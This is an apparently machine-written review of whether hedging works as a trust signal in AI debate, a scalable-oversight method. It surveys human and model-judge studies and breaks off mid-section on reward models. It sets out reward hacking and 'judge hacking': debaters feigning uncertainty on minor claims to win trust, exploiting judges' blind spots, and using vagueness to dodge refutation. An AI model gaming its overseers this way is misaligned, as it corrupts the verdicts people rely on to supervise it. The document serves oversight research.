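# Expressed uncertainty as a trust signal in AI debate, and whether debaters would learn to fake it

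## What a debate judge sees when an AI sounds sure or unsure

Debate is a method for supervising AI models on questions their supervisors could not settle alone. Two models argue over a question, a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner, and training rewards the model that won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, and researchers now treat it as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

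A debate judge sees each model's wording as well as its argument. Two models can offer the same evidence but leave different impressions if one writes "certainly" and the other writes "I may be wrong about this". If those impressions affect verdicts, training will favor the wording that wins more often.

### The debate game

In AI debate, a debater is a model that developers train or prompt to convince a judge that its side of a question is right. The judge can be a person or another model. In the simplest version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

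Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer and looks like the better answer until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply narrows the dispute until it reaches a statement the judge can assess without help.

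The method depends on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend an entire false case against an opponent who needs to find only one flaw in it. If that is true, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

Some of the support for this is mathematical. If two perfect debaters argue before an algorithm whose checking time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, the algorithm can decide any question in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in any game of polynomial length. Unlike real judges, though, the judge in this proof never makes a mistake.

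The original experiment also left out much of what makes real judges err. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, or sound sure or unsure about it.

Arguments in English are a harder test, and one result is encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people written debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The share of judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% after. A single model arguing for one assigned answer produced no such gain. However, the researchers only prompted the debaters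 and did not train them on the judges' verdicts.

### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to do that training. The model produces many outputs, a scorer gives each one a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In debate, the score comes from the judge's verdict.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one model to play both a solver, which answers a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacks the answer. A weaker judge model, which stays fixed throughout training, votes eight times on each debate. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. When people are the judges, their time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict their verdicts. This would be a reward model, which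 is trained on human preferences and scores answers during training.

The training algorithm receives only a numerical reward based on the judge's vote. Suppose a judge votes for sound arguments 70% of the time, but 75% of the time when they open with "It is well established that". The phrase then raises the win rate by five percentage points, whatever follows it, so training will make it more common even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

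This is reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting errors in the scorer instead of doing the task better. For example, when Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, they saw authoritative language emerge in wrong answers that the judge accepted. Carro and colleagues call the debate version "judge hacking".

A judge's random errors do little harm here, because no wording reliably produces them. Systematic errors do more harm, and *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) reports on debates between people that OpenAI ran in 2019. It compares the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist a reason to be lazy and wrong in a way that looks good.

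Debate is supposed to keep an AI from misleading the judge by giving a second AI a reason to object. That works well against a false statement of fact, because the opponent can cite the rule that contradicts it or point out the missing step in a proof. It probably works less well when the misleading part is how sure or unsure the debater sounds.

There is recent evidence that a debater's style affects verdicts even when an opponent is present. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to add length, jargon, fallacies or an early anchor. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The team kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge,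 so the figure doesn't measure the effect of a typical rewrite. The study also didn't test confidence as a style.

### Hedges, boosters and what they can tell a judge

A hedge weakens a claim ("The bridge will *probably* hold"), and a booster strengthens one ("The bridge will *certainly* hold"). *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) uses the broader labels "weakener" and "strengthener". It separates weakeners that make the content of a claim less precise ("*about* forty tonnes") from those that lower the speaker's commitment to it ("*I think* it holds forty tonnes"). Of the two, the second kind matters for how confident a debater seems.

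A speaker can also express doubt by stating a limitation. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review of health communication, separates hedging words such as "might" from caveats such as a warning that the sample was small. The difference is large in a debate, because an opponent can look up the sample size but has nothing to check when a speaker only says "might".

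Researchers often measure hedging by counting words from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "perhaps", "might" and "unclear" as hedges and "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly" as boosters, and ignores any match with a negation in the three words before it. These counts measure how often a model sounds unsure, but judging whether it sounds unsure in the right places requires two further ideas.

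A debater is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it says "45% likely" about a hundred answers, about 45 of them are right. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. If a debater says 90% on every answer it gets right and 60% on every answer it gets wrong, its confidence discriminates perfectly. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

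A debater can be well calibrated without its confidence separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A debater that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its stated confidence doesn't help the judge decide which answers to doubt.

Words are harder to score than percentages, because listeners disagree about what they mean. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. To get around this they use a statistic called Yule's Y, which needs only four counts: hedged answers that were wrong (a), hedged answers that were right (b), boosted answers that were wrong (c) and boosted answers that were right (d). In its standard form,

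Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc)).

Y equals 1 if every hedge falls on a wrong answer and every booster on a right one, and −1 in the reverse case. Suppose a debater gives 100 answers. It hedges 40, of which 30 are wrong, and boosts 60, of which 50 are right. Y is then about 0.59, and the debater's hedges are a decent guide to its mistakes. If the same debater scattered its 40 hedges at random, Y would drop to about zero, but a judge reading one debate would have no way to notice the difference, because the number of hedges would be the same.

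Feigned hedging is hedging that does not reflect the speaker's own uncertainty and serves to win the judge's trust. A model's own uncertainty needs a measurable stand-in, such as the probability it assigns to its answer or how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, both of which Ulmer and colleagues describe. A debater is feigning if it gives the same answer in 99 of 100 attempts but has learned to open with "I'm honestly not sure, but" because judges like it. A speaker who has no doubt may also hedge to be polite, which is not feigning in this sense. People do this more often with a boss or a teacher, and models may pick up the habit from the human-written text they learn from.

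### Belief in the claim and trust in the speaker

A hedge can change both a judge's belief in a claim and their trust in the debater, meaning how honest or competent they think the debater is. It usually lowers belief in the claim but may raise trust in the debater. Ulmer and colleagues draw on a similar division in the psychology of communication, where credibility depends on how plausible the content is and how reliable the source seems.

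Suppose two debaters argue over where a warehouse fire began, and the judge cannot see the inspector's file. The first debater writes that the fire began in the wiring, that the deepest scorch marks lie behind the fuse box, and that "the breaker probably tripped before the alarm, but I can't be sure from the log." The second answers that the fire certainly began in the kitchen and the breaker certainly tripped afterwards. The judge believes the first debater's point about the breaker less than if the debater had stated it flatly. But the judge may trust the claim about the scorch marks more, reasoning that a debater who admits doubt about the breaker would also have admitted any doubt about the scorch marks.

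Some invented numbers show how much a hedge can help. Suppose the judge expects an honest debater's unchecked claims to be true 95% of the time and a dishonest debater's 50% of the time. If the judge thinks the first debater has a 60% chance of being honest, it gives the scorch marks claim a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. If the hedge raises the chance of honesty to 80%, that probability rises to 0.86. The probability of the breaker claim might fall from 0.77 to 0.60, but the case rests mostly on the scorch marks, so the hedge still helps the debater. If it had hedged about the scorch marks instead, it might well have lost. A debater that learned to hedge for effect would therefore hedge on the claims that matter least to its case.

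*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites work by Johnson and Slovic in which admitting uncertainty could make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. Admitting uncertainty could therefore help or hurt a debater when the judge decides on a verdict.

The effect of sounding sure or unsure also depends on how much the judge checks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker model judges on code and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, a critic made the judge's labels more accurate. In the other two, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise rather than a claim to verify. A judge who verifies a claim has little need to trust the debater who made it, but a judge who knows less than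 the debaters will leave many claims unchecked, and trust matters for those.

Reputation helps keep such signals honest between people. According to *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, a speaker who asserts a claim flatly risks more than one who hedges if the claim turns out to be false. A debater in the basic game has no reputation to lose because each debate is a separate game, so the judge has to infer honesty from the text of that debate.

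### Giving credit for doubt

The case for rewarding expressed uncertainty starts from the fact that confident wording misleads judges. People tend to read confidence as expertise, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* calls this "the confidence heuristic". Confidence backfires when listeners learn that the speaker was wrong, but debate is for questions where they mostly won't find out. Models can also be wrong without sounding unsure. In a March 2025 test of chatbots by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, which Ulmer and colleagues cite, ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses. Telling judges to credit a debater who admits doubt therefore looks like a natural correction.

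Irving and colleagues proposed that judges reward debaters who admit ignorance, but only if the debater also argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could answer every question with "nobody can know" and win. They add that developers can only partly measure this balance, because they would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time but might not notice if a debater should have pleaded ignorance and the judge didn't catch it. For arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state a confidence level for each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

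Both proposals require more than a humble tone. A judge told only to "credit uncertainty" would reward the wording, since the judge can't see whether the debater is actually in doubt. Hedging can also make a debater harder to beat, because a vague "might" leaves room to reinterpret a claim later. In the OpenAI debates, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often avoided being pinned down and used ambiguity to claim they had meant whatever was most convenient.

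Hedging can also hurt a debater. It makes the judge believe the claim somewhat less, and the opponent can quote the hedge as an admission of doubt. Whether this is enough to stop debaters from learning to fake uncertainty depends on how these losses compare with the trust that hedging gains, and on how training responds to the difference.

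## How people respond to confidence and hedging

Researchers have measured fairly well how much less people believe a speaker who hedges, usually by showing people an AI's answer with or without a hedge and recording whether they accept it. There is less evidence on trust, and most of it concerns how competent the AI seems or whether people would use it again, rather than how honest it seems.

### What a hedge costs in belief

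The simplest measurement comes from a trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-five people in the United States got hard questions about capital cities, with help from an AI agent called Marvin. They saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", without the answer itself, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

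| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "With pretty high certainty it's" | 92% |

With 25 participants, 4% is one person, so the small differences between phrases mean little, but the large ones are clear. People relied on about 89% of answers with boosters such as "certainly", 86% of plain statements such as "The answer is", and 10% of answers with hedges. Adding "certainly" to a plain statement therefore barely increased reliance. Mild hedges reduced reliance much less than strong ones.

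The game probably exaggerates how much a hedge lowers people's belief in an answer. Players could always look an answer up, and a player who thinks a hedged answer is 45% likely to be right will do so just like one who thinks it is 5% likely.

The effect is much smaller when people can read the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Of these, 290 also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". For another, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

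People who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% in the first-person group and 77.6% in the impersonal group. Only the drop in the first-person group was statistically significant. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weaker evidence for the effect of first-person wording than it appears. Kim and colleagues also compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, and there the impersonal hedges had the larger effect. They lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%.

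Although the hedges were random, they made people more accurate. On questions the AI got wrong, people answered 33.0% correctly without hedges and 47.8% with first-person hedges, while people who never saw the AI's answers did best, at 64.7%. Hedging barely changed accuracy on the other questions. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, and a search can show whether an answer is right even if the hedge was random. A debate judge with no outside source would not get this benefit.

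People are poor at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones when they can't check them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. With ordinary explanations, the AUROC of these estimates was 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model, which is a little better than guessing. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates matched the models' actual accuracy less well than the models' own probabilities did.

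Part of the study varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence rose as the model went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". Length therefore worked much like a booster, so a debater might be able to offset some of the belief lost by hedging if the speech is long.

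Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence ("not sure" for a low probability, "sure" for a high one). Both gaps narrowed. No group of people saw only matched explanations, but the result suggests that wording can convey useful information when it matches the model's confidence.

More detail about uncertainty does not reliably make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

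Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The step-by-step display barely changed agreement but reduced checking. The estimated share of questions on which people clicked a source link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the share on which they searched the web fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. None of the displays made people more accurate. The displays looked quite different, and the step-by-step one laid out supporting and opposing points in a diagram, so the layout may have caused some of these effects. Still, people checked the AI less when it itemised its doubts, which counts against the idea that a judge should reward a debater for doing so.

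### Why it matters where the hedges fall

Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, and Steyvers and colleagues sorted them afterward. A 2026 experiment instead compared well-placed and badly placed hedges directly, in a two-player puzzle. A person, the Helper, sees a target pattern and tells an AI, the Worker, which pieces to place. Only the Worker sees the 24 available pieces. If the Helper asks for "the pink piece" and several are pink, the Worker may place the wrong one and report that it has placed the piece, and the Helper cannot tell.

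In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to judge the Worker's moves in recordings of such games from the Helper's position. For each move, participants rated how likely it was that the Worker had picked the right piece and how confident it sounded, then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The Worker was right only about 36% of the time, so a good judge would have turned down most of the moves.

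| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Worker's original message | 78% | 79% | 85.5 |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 85.7 |
| The description, with hedges that the experimenters placed on wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 58.5 |
| The description, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 56.6 |
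| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% | 83.3 |

People who saw only the original messages accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A precise description helped a lot, even though the Worker sounded just as confident, because people could compare the description with what the Helper had asked for.

The experimenters then added hedges to the descriptions. In one version, they used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People accepted far fewer wrong moves and almost as many right ones, and they did about as well as people who could see the board. No real system could hedge this way, since it would have to know which of its moves were wrong.

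In the more realistic version, the model had to state how likely each piece was to be the one the Helper meant. A hedge appeared whenever these probabilities were spread widely enough over several pieces. Poelitz and colleagues set the threshold so that hedges would be about as common as errors. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have identified errors nearly as well.

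These hedges did little to stop people from accepting wrong moves. People accepted wrong moves 50% of the time with the hedges and 57% of the time with the description alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 13 hedges on right moves seem to have done considerable harm. People accepted those moves 87% of the time without the hedge and 49% of the time with it, though this comparison covers few moves and the researchers treat it as descriptive.

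The two hedged versions sounded almost equally unsure, at 58.5 and 56.6 out of 100. With both versions, people noticed the hedges and became more cautious. Their decisions differed between the two because different moves were hedged.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose people accept 80% of unhedged moves and 40% of hedged ones, whether or not the move is right. Out of 100 moves, 60 are wrong and 40 are right, and the Worker hedges 30. If all 30 hedges fall on wrong moves, people accept 60% of the wrong moves and 80% of the right ones. If the hedges fall at random, 18 on wrong moves and 12 on right ones, people accept 68% of both. They have become more cautious and no better at telling the two apart. In general, if a hedge lowers acceptance by an amount *d*, then

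change in the gap between right and wrong moves = *d* × (share of wrong moves hedged − share of right moves hedged).

This formula does not include the total number of hedges, so a rule that rewards a debater for hedging often could leave the judge no better informed, or worse informed if the debater mainly hedges true claims.

The badly placed hedges in this experiment followed the model's stated uncertainty and were not feigned, but that uncertainty was a poor guide to the model's errors. In separate tests, Poelitz and colleagues surrounded the right piece with similar ones and found that errors rose sharply while stated uncertainty hardly changed. The model tended to settle on a single look-alike with nearly as much confidence as it had placed in the right piece. A debater could therefore report its doubts faithfully and still steer a judge away from its best claims, because it does not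 know where it is likely to be wrong.

The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether hedging one claim makes people trust the speaker's other claims more. When the model's uncertainty determined where the hedges went, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose from 56% to 62%, which would fit people taking a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. When the experimenters chose where the hedges went, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%, so the hedges may have made people warier of everything the Worker did. Either change could be noise. The participants were also judging recordings, so they never faced the consequences of accepting a bad move.

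### What a hedge does for trust in the speaker

Kim and colleagues measured trust separately from belief, with a questionnaire at the end of the medical task. One scale measured how trustworthy people found the system, including its ability, benevolence and integrity. Scores were 3.90 out of 5 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones, and none of these differences was significant. Another scale measured whether people wanted to use the system. First-person hedges hurt this score, which fell from 3.25 to 2.91, but impersonal hedges did not. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal".

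Hedging half of the answers at random neither increased trust nor destroyed it, but first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system again. People may have attributed first-person hedges to the AI and impersonal ones to the question. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. If debate judges reason the same way, a debater would do better to write "the evidence is unclear" than "I am not sure".

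Most participants assumed that the system hedged because it had trouble answering the question. Only a handful suspected a tactic to improve how it came across, including one who wrote that the AI hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". Participants thought they were using a search engine, so they had no obvious reason to expect flattery. A debate judge knows that both debaters are trying to win and may be more suspicious of hedging, though none of these experiments tested that.

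A second trivia game comes closer to a debate judge's position because each participant met two agents. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people answered the same 30 geography questions with each agent, again without seeing the agents' answers. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" on 20 questions. On the other ten, one agent used boosters and the other used strong hedges.

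Participants rated the confident agent's competence at 3.35 out of 5 and the unconfident agent's at 2.45. They were also more willing to work with the confident agent again (74% against 39.8%). They had no evidence that the confident agent was right more often, so the wording alone produced the difference. This is the confidence heuristic, usually cited to a 2004 study by Price and Stone of how people judge human advisers.

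People did rely slightly more on the unconfident agent's moderate phrases (57.4% of the time) than on the same phrases from the confident agent (52.4%). "I'm pretty sure" sounds like a strong endorsement from a speaker who often says "I'm not sure", but like doubt from one who is usually certain. A debater could exploit this contrast, but the gain of five percentage points is small compared with the loss in perceived competence.

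The advantage of sounding confident can reverse once listeners learn that the speaker was wrong, as Tenney and colleagues (2007) and Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found in studies of witness and adviser credibility.

Zhou and colleagues gave participants this kind of feedback in a longer version of the Marvin game. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up instead. When boosters always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, people made the best choice 97% of the time.

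For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds and was then perfectly calibrated for the remaining 30. These people made good choices in only 86% of the later rounds. A third group saw five right answers with hedges in the early rounds but recovered almost completely, making good choices in 98% of the later rounds. Early overconfidence thus did more lasting harm than early underconfidence. It also led people to ignore hedges slightly more often, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

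A debate judge would mostly get no such feedback, so an overconfident debater pays only if its opponent exposes the mistake during the debate.

### Hedging and persuasion

In all of these experiments, the AI only offered an answer. A persuader is closer to a debater because it tries to get the listener to choose a particular side. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz experiment with 1,242 people. Some took the quiz, while others tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer over live chat and earned money when they succeeded. For some quiz takers, the persuader was instead Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

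When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was widest when the persuader argued for the wrong answer, which quiz takers chose 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with people. Claude also hedged less than the human persuaders did. But how densely persuaders hedged did not predict whether quiz takers chose the answer they argued for, so the data do not show that hedging made people less persuasive.

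Persuaders who used more words of extreme certainty did have more success. The researchers counted these "maximizers", such as "completely" and "totally", separately from milder intensifiers such as "deeply". Claude used more maximizers than people did, and the researchers estimated that this accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of its advantage.

That estimate is a correlation. The study randomly assigned quiz takers to Claude or a person, but it didn't randomly assign the wording, so maximizers may simply occur alongside other features of Claude's writing, such as length. Claude's messages were about five times as long as the human ones. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive overall. The finding about hedges has the same weakness, since skilled persuaders may hedge where it does no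 harm.

Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterward, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no comparable drop with human persuaders. This analysis was also exploratory, and people who resist once may be harder to persuade in general, although that would not explain the difference between Claude and human persuaders. The result suggests that an AI debater may lose more credibility than a human one when a judge recognizes that it is arguing for a wrong answer.

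The value of a hedge also seems to depend on what the audience is looking for. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, counted hedges in two collections of arguments. One has about 5,300 short arguments from formal debate events, and crowd workers rated each argument by whether they would recommend it for a speech. The other has 11,567 comments from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and award a point to anyone who changes their mind.

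In the debate collection, arguments with more hedges had slightly lower ratings. On ChangeMyView, comments with more hedges were slightly more likely to change the poster's mind, with each extra hedge multiplying the odds of success by about 1.03. If that multiplier applied to every added hedge, ten more hedges would raise a comment's chance of success from 50% to about 57%.

One explanation is that people on ChangeMyView are deciding whether to give up an opinion. Hedging is one form of what psychologists call "conversational receptiveness", which is wording that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views. A hedge may make it easier to concede a point without feeling beaten. The raters in the debate collection had nothing to concede, and may have read a hedge as weakness.

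These findings are also correlations, and very weak ones. Hedging explained about 0.3% of the variation in the debate ratings, and its contribution on ChangeMyView was also tiny. Longer comments contain more hedges, so some of the effect on the forum may come from length. A debate judge is more like the raters than the forum's users, because the judge usually has no opinion to defend at the start.

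### From one answer to two opponents

The experiments suggest that hedging can help a speaker in a few situations. The best supported is when the listener later learns that the claim was false, because a confident speaker would have lost credibility. Hedging may also help when the listener would have to give up an existing opinion to accept the claim, or when it makes the speaker's next claim sound stronger by contrast, but the evidence for these is a weak correlation and a five-point difference in a trivia game. However, hedging consistently and substantially reduces listeners' belief in the hedged claim, and it lowers their opinion of the speaker's competence.

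These numbers don't transfer directly to debate. A person who doubts Marvin's answer can look it up, but a judge who doubts one debater still has to pick a winner, and the other debater may be no more reliable. If the two give opposite answers and both sound certain, the judge knows that at least one is overconfident. Certainty is then a poor reason to prefer either side, and hedging might hurt a debater less than it hurts a single assistant answering a question. It might also hurt more, since a confident opponent makes the hesitant debater look worse by comparison, as happened to the unconfident agent in the two-agent game. No experiment described here put a hedging speaker against a confident one arguing for the opposite answer.

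Another difference is that in most of these studies the speaker hedged the answer itself, not a minor point as in the warehouse fire example. The closest thing to a test of minor hedges is the step-by-step display in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, which showed doubts about individual parts of an answer. People checked the answer less and agreed with it about as often as before. If judges respond the same way, a debater could use small admissions to avoid scrutiny without making judges much less likely to believe its main claim.

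An opponent can also provide some of the feedback that a judge otherwise lacks. If one debater says that the breaker "certainly" tripped after the fire began, and the other quotes a log showing that it tripped before, the judge learns that the first debater was overconfident. A debater that had said "probably" would lose less credibility. This gives debaters a reason to hedge claims that an opponent can refute, including some that they really doubt. But if nobody can check a false claim during the debate, a debater is still safest stating it confidently.

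## How automated scoring treats hedges, and why trained models sound sure

In debate training, the scorer is usually a judge model or a reward model, so how it scores hedges shapes the debater's wording more directly than a human reader's reaction does. Most of the scorers researchers have tested give hedged answers lower scores, sometimes even when the scorer is given the correct answer.

### Model judges

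The most detailed test is EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). It adds a hedge or a booster to an answer without changing the content, then checks whether a judge model changes its verdict. GPT-4o inserted the hedges and boosters, drawing on the 20 of each that language models used most often, and people checked that the results read naturally.

In the first half of EMBER, the judge gets a factual question, a reference answer and one model's answer, and marks that answer correct or incorrect. Since the judge has the reference answer, a hedge gives it no useful information. The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's answers, by whether the answer was right and how it was worded.

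| Judge | Right, plain | Right, boosted | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Adding a hedge to right answers lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 19 percentage points and Llama-3-8B's by 47. Both also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged, so the hedge made them stricter in general. GPT-4-turbo was the exception and became slightly more lenient. Boosters didn't raise any judge's acceptance of right answers, and they lowered it for most.

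Some of the hedges may have sounded like refusals. One answer in EMBER opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict grader could reasonably count as not answering. Nine people who graded samples of the same material didn't read the hedges that way. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and boosted answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. People in the trivia games relied on hedges when they had nothing else to go on, but these graders had the reference answer and ignored the hedges. Most of the judge models also had the reference answer, but hedges still affected their grading.

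The second half of EMBER sets a hedged response against a confident one, which none of the experiments with people did. The judge sees an instruction and two responses, one right and one wrong, and has to pick the right one. There are 823 such pairs, each in all nine combinations of plain, hedged and boosted wording. Judges see every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first response. The next table shows how often they picked the right one.

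| Judge | Both plain | Right one hedged, wrong one plain | Right one hedged, wrong one boosted | Both hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% | 93.1% |

Every judge was less accurate when only the right response was hedged. Against a hedged response, a wrong one also did better with plain wording than with emphatic wording, so an opponent gains nothing by sounding more certain. When both responses were hedged, accuracy changed little for most judges. The damage therefore comes from one side hedging while the other doesn't, as when an honest debater faces a bluffing one. However, these responses don't answer each other, and in a real debate, one side could also quote the other's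 hedge or expose its bluff.

A hedge matters more when the two responses are close in quality. EMBER had Llama-3-70B compare ordinary responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, where both might be right or both wrong. The judge preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges only to GPT-4o's responses cut that to 22.8%. Prompts designed to make judges fairer reduced the bias somewhat but did not remove it.

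All five of those judges are now old. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran a related test on newer ones with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They took pairs of responses and had a model rewrite the one people had preferred to sound less assertive and the other to sound more assertive. A second model then checked that the preferred response was still better, and 351 pairs passed. The researchers counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewrite.

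The rate was 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.0% for Kimi K2, 10.3% for o4-mini and 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1. Models fine-tuned for judging did much worse, at 26.3% to 68.4%. Stronger general-purpose models therefore seem much less sensitive to assertive wording, and current ones may do better still, since the newest judges in this test date from 2025.

Some of these reversals are probably noise, because any rewrite can change a close verdict. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Its true sensitivity to assertiveness is therefore hard to estimate, but may well be below 5.9%.

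### Reward models and the people they imitate

A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which an annotator preferred one. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other, usually with a formula that turns the difference between two scores *R* into a probability:

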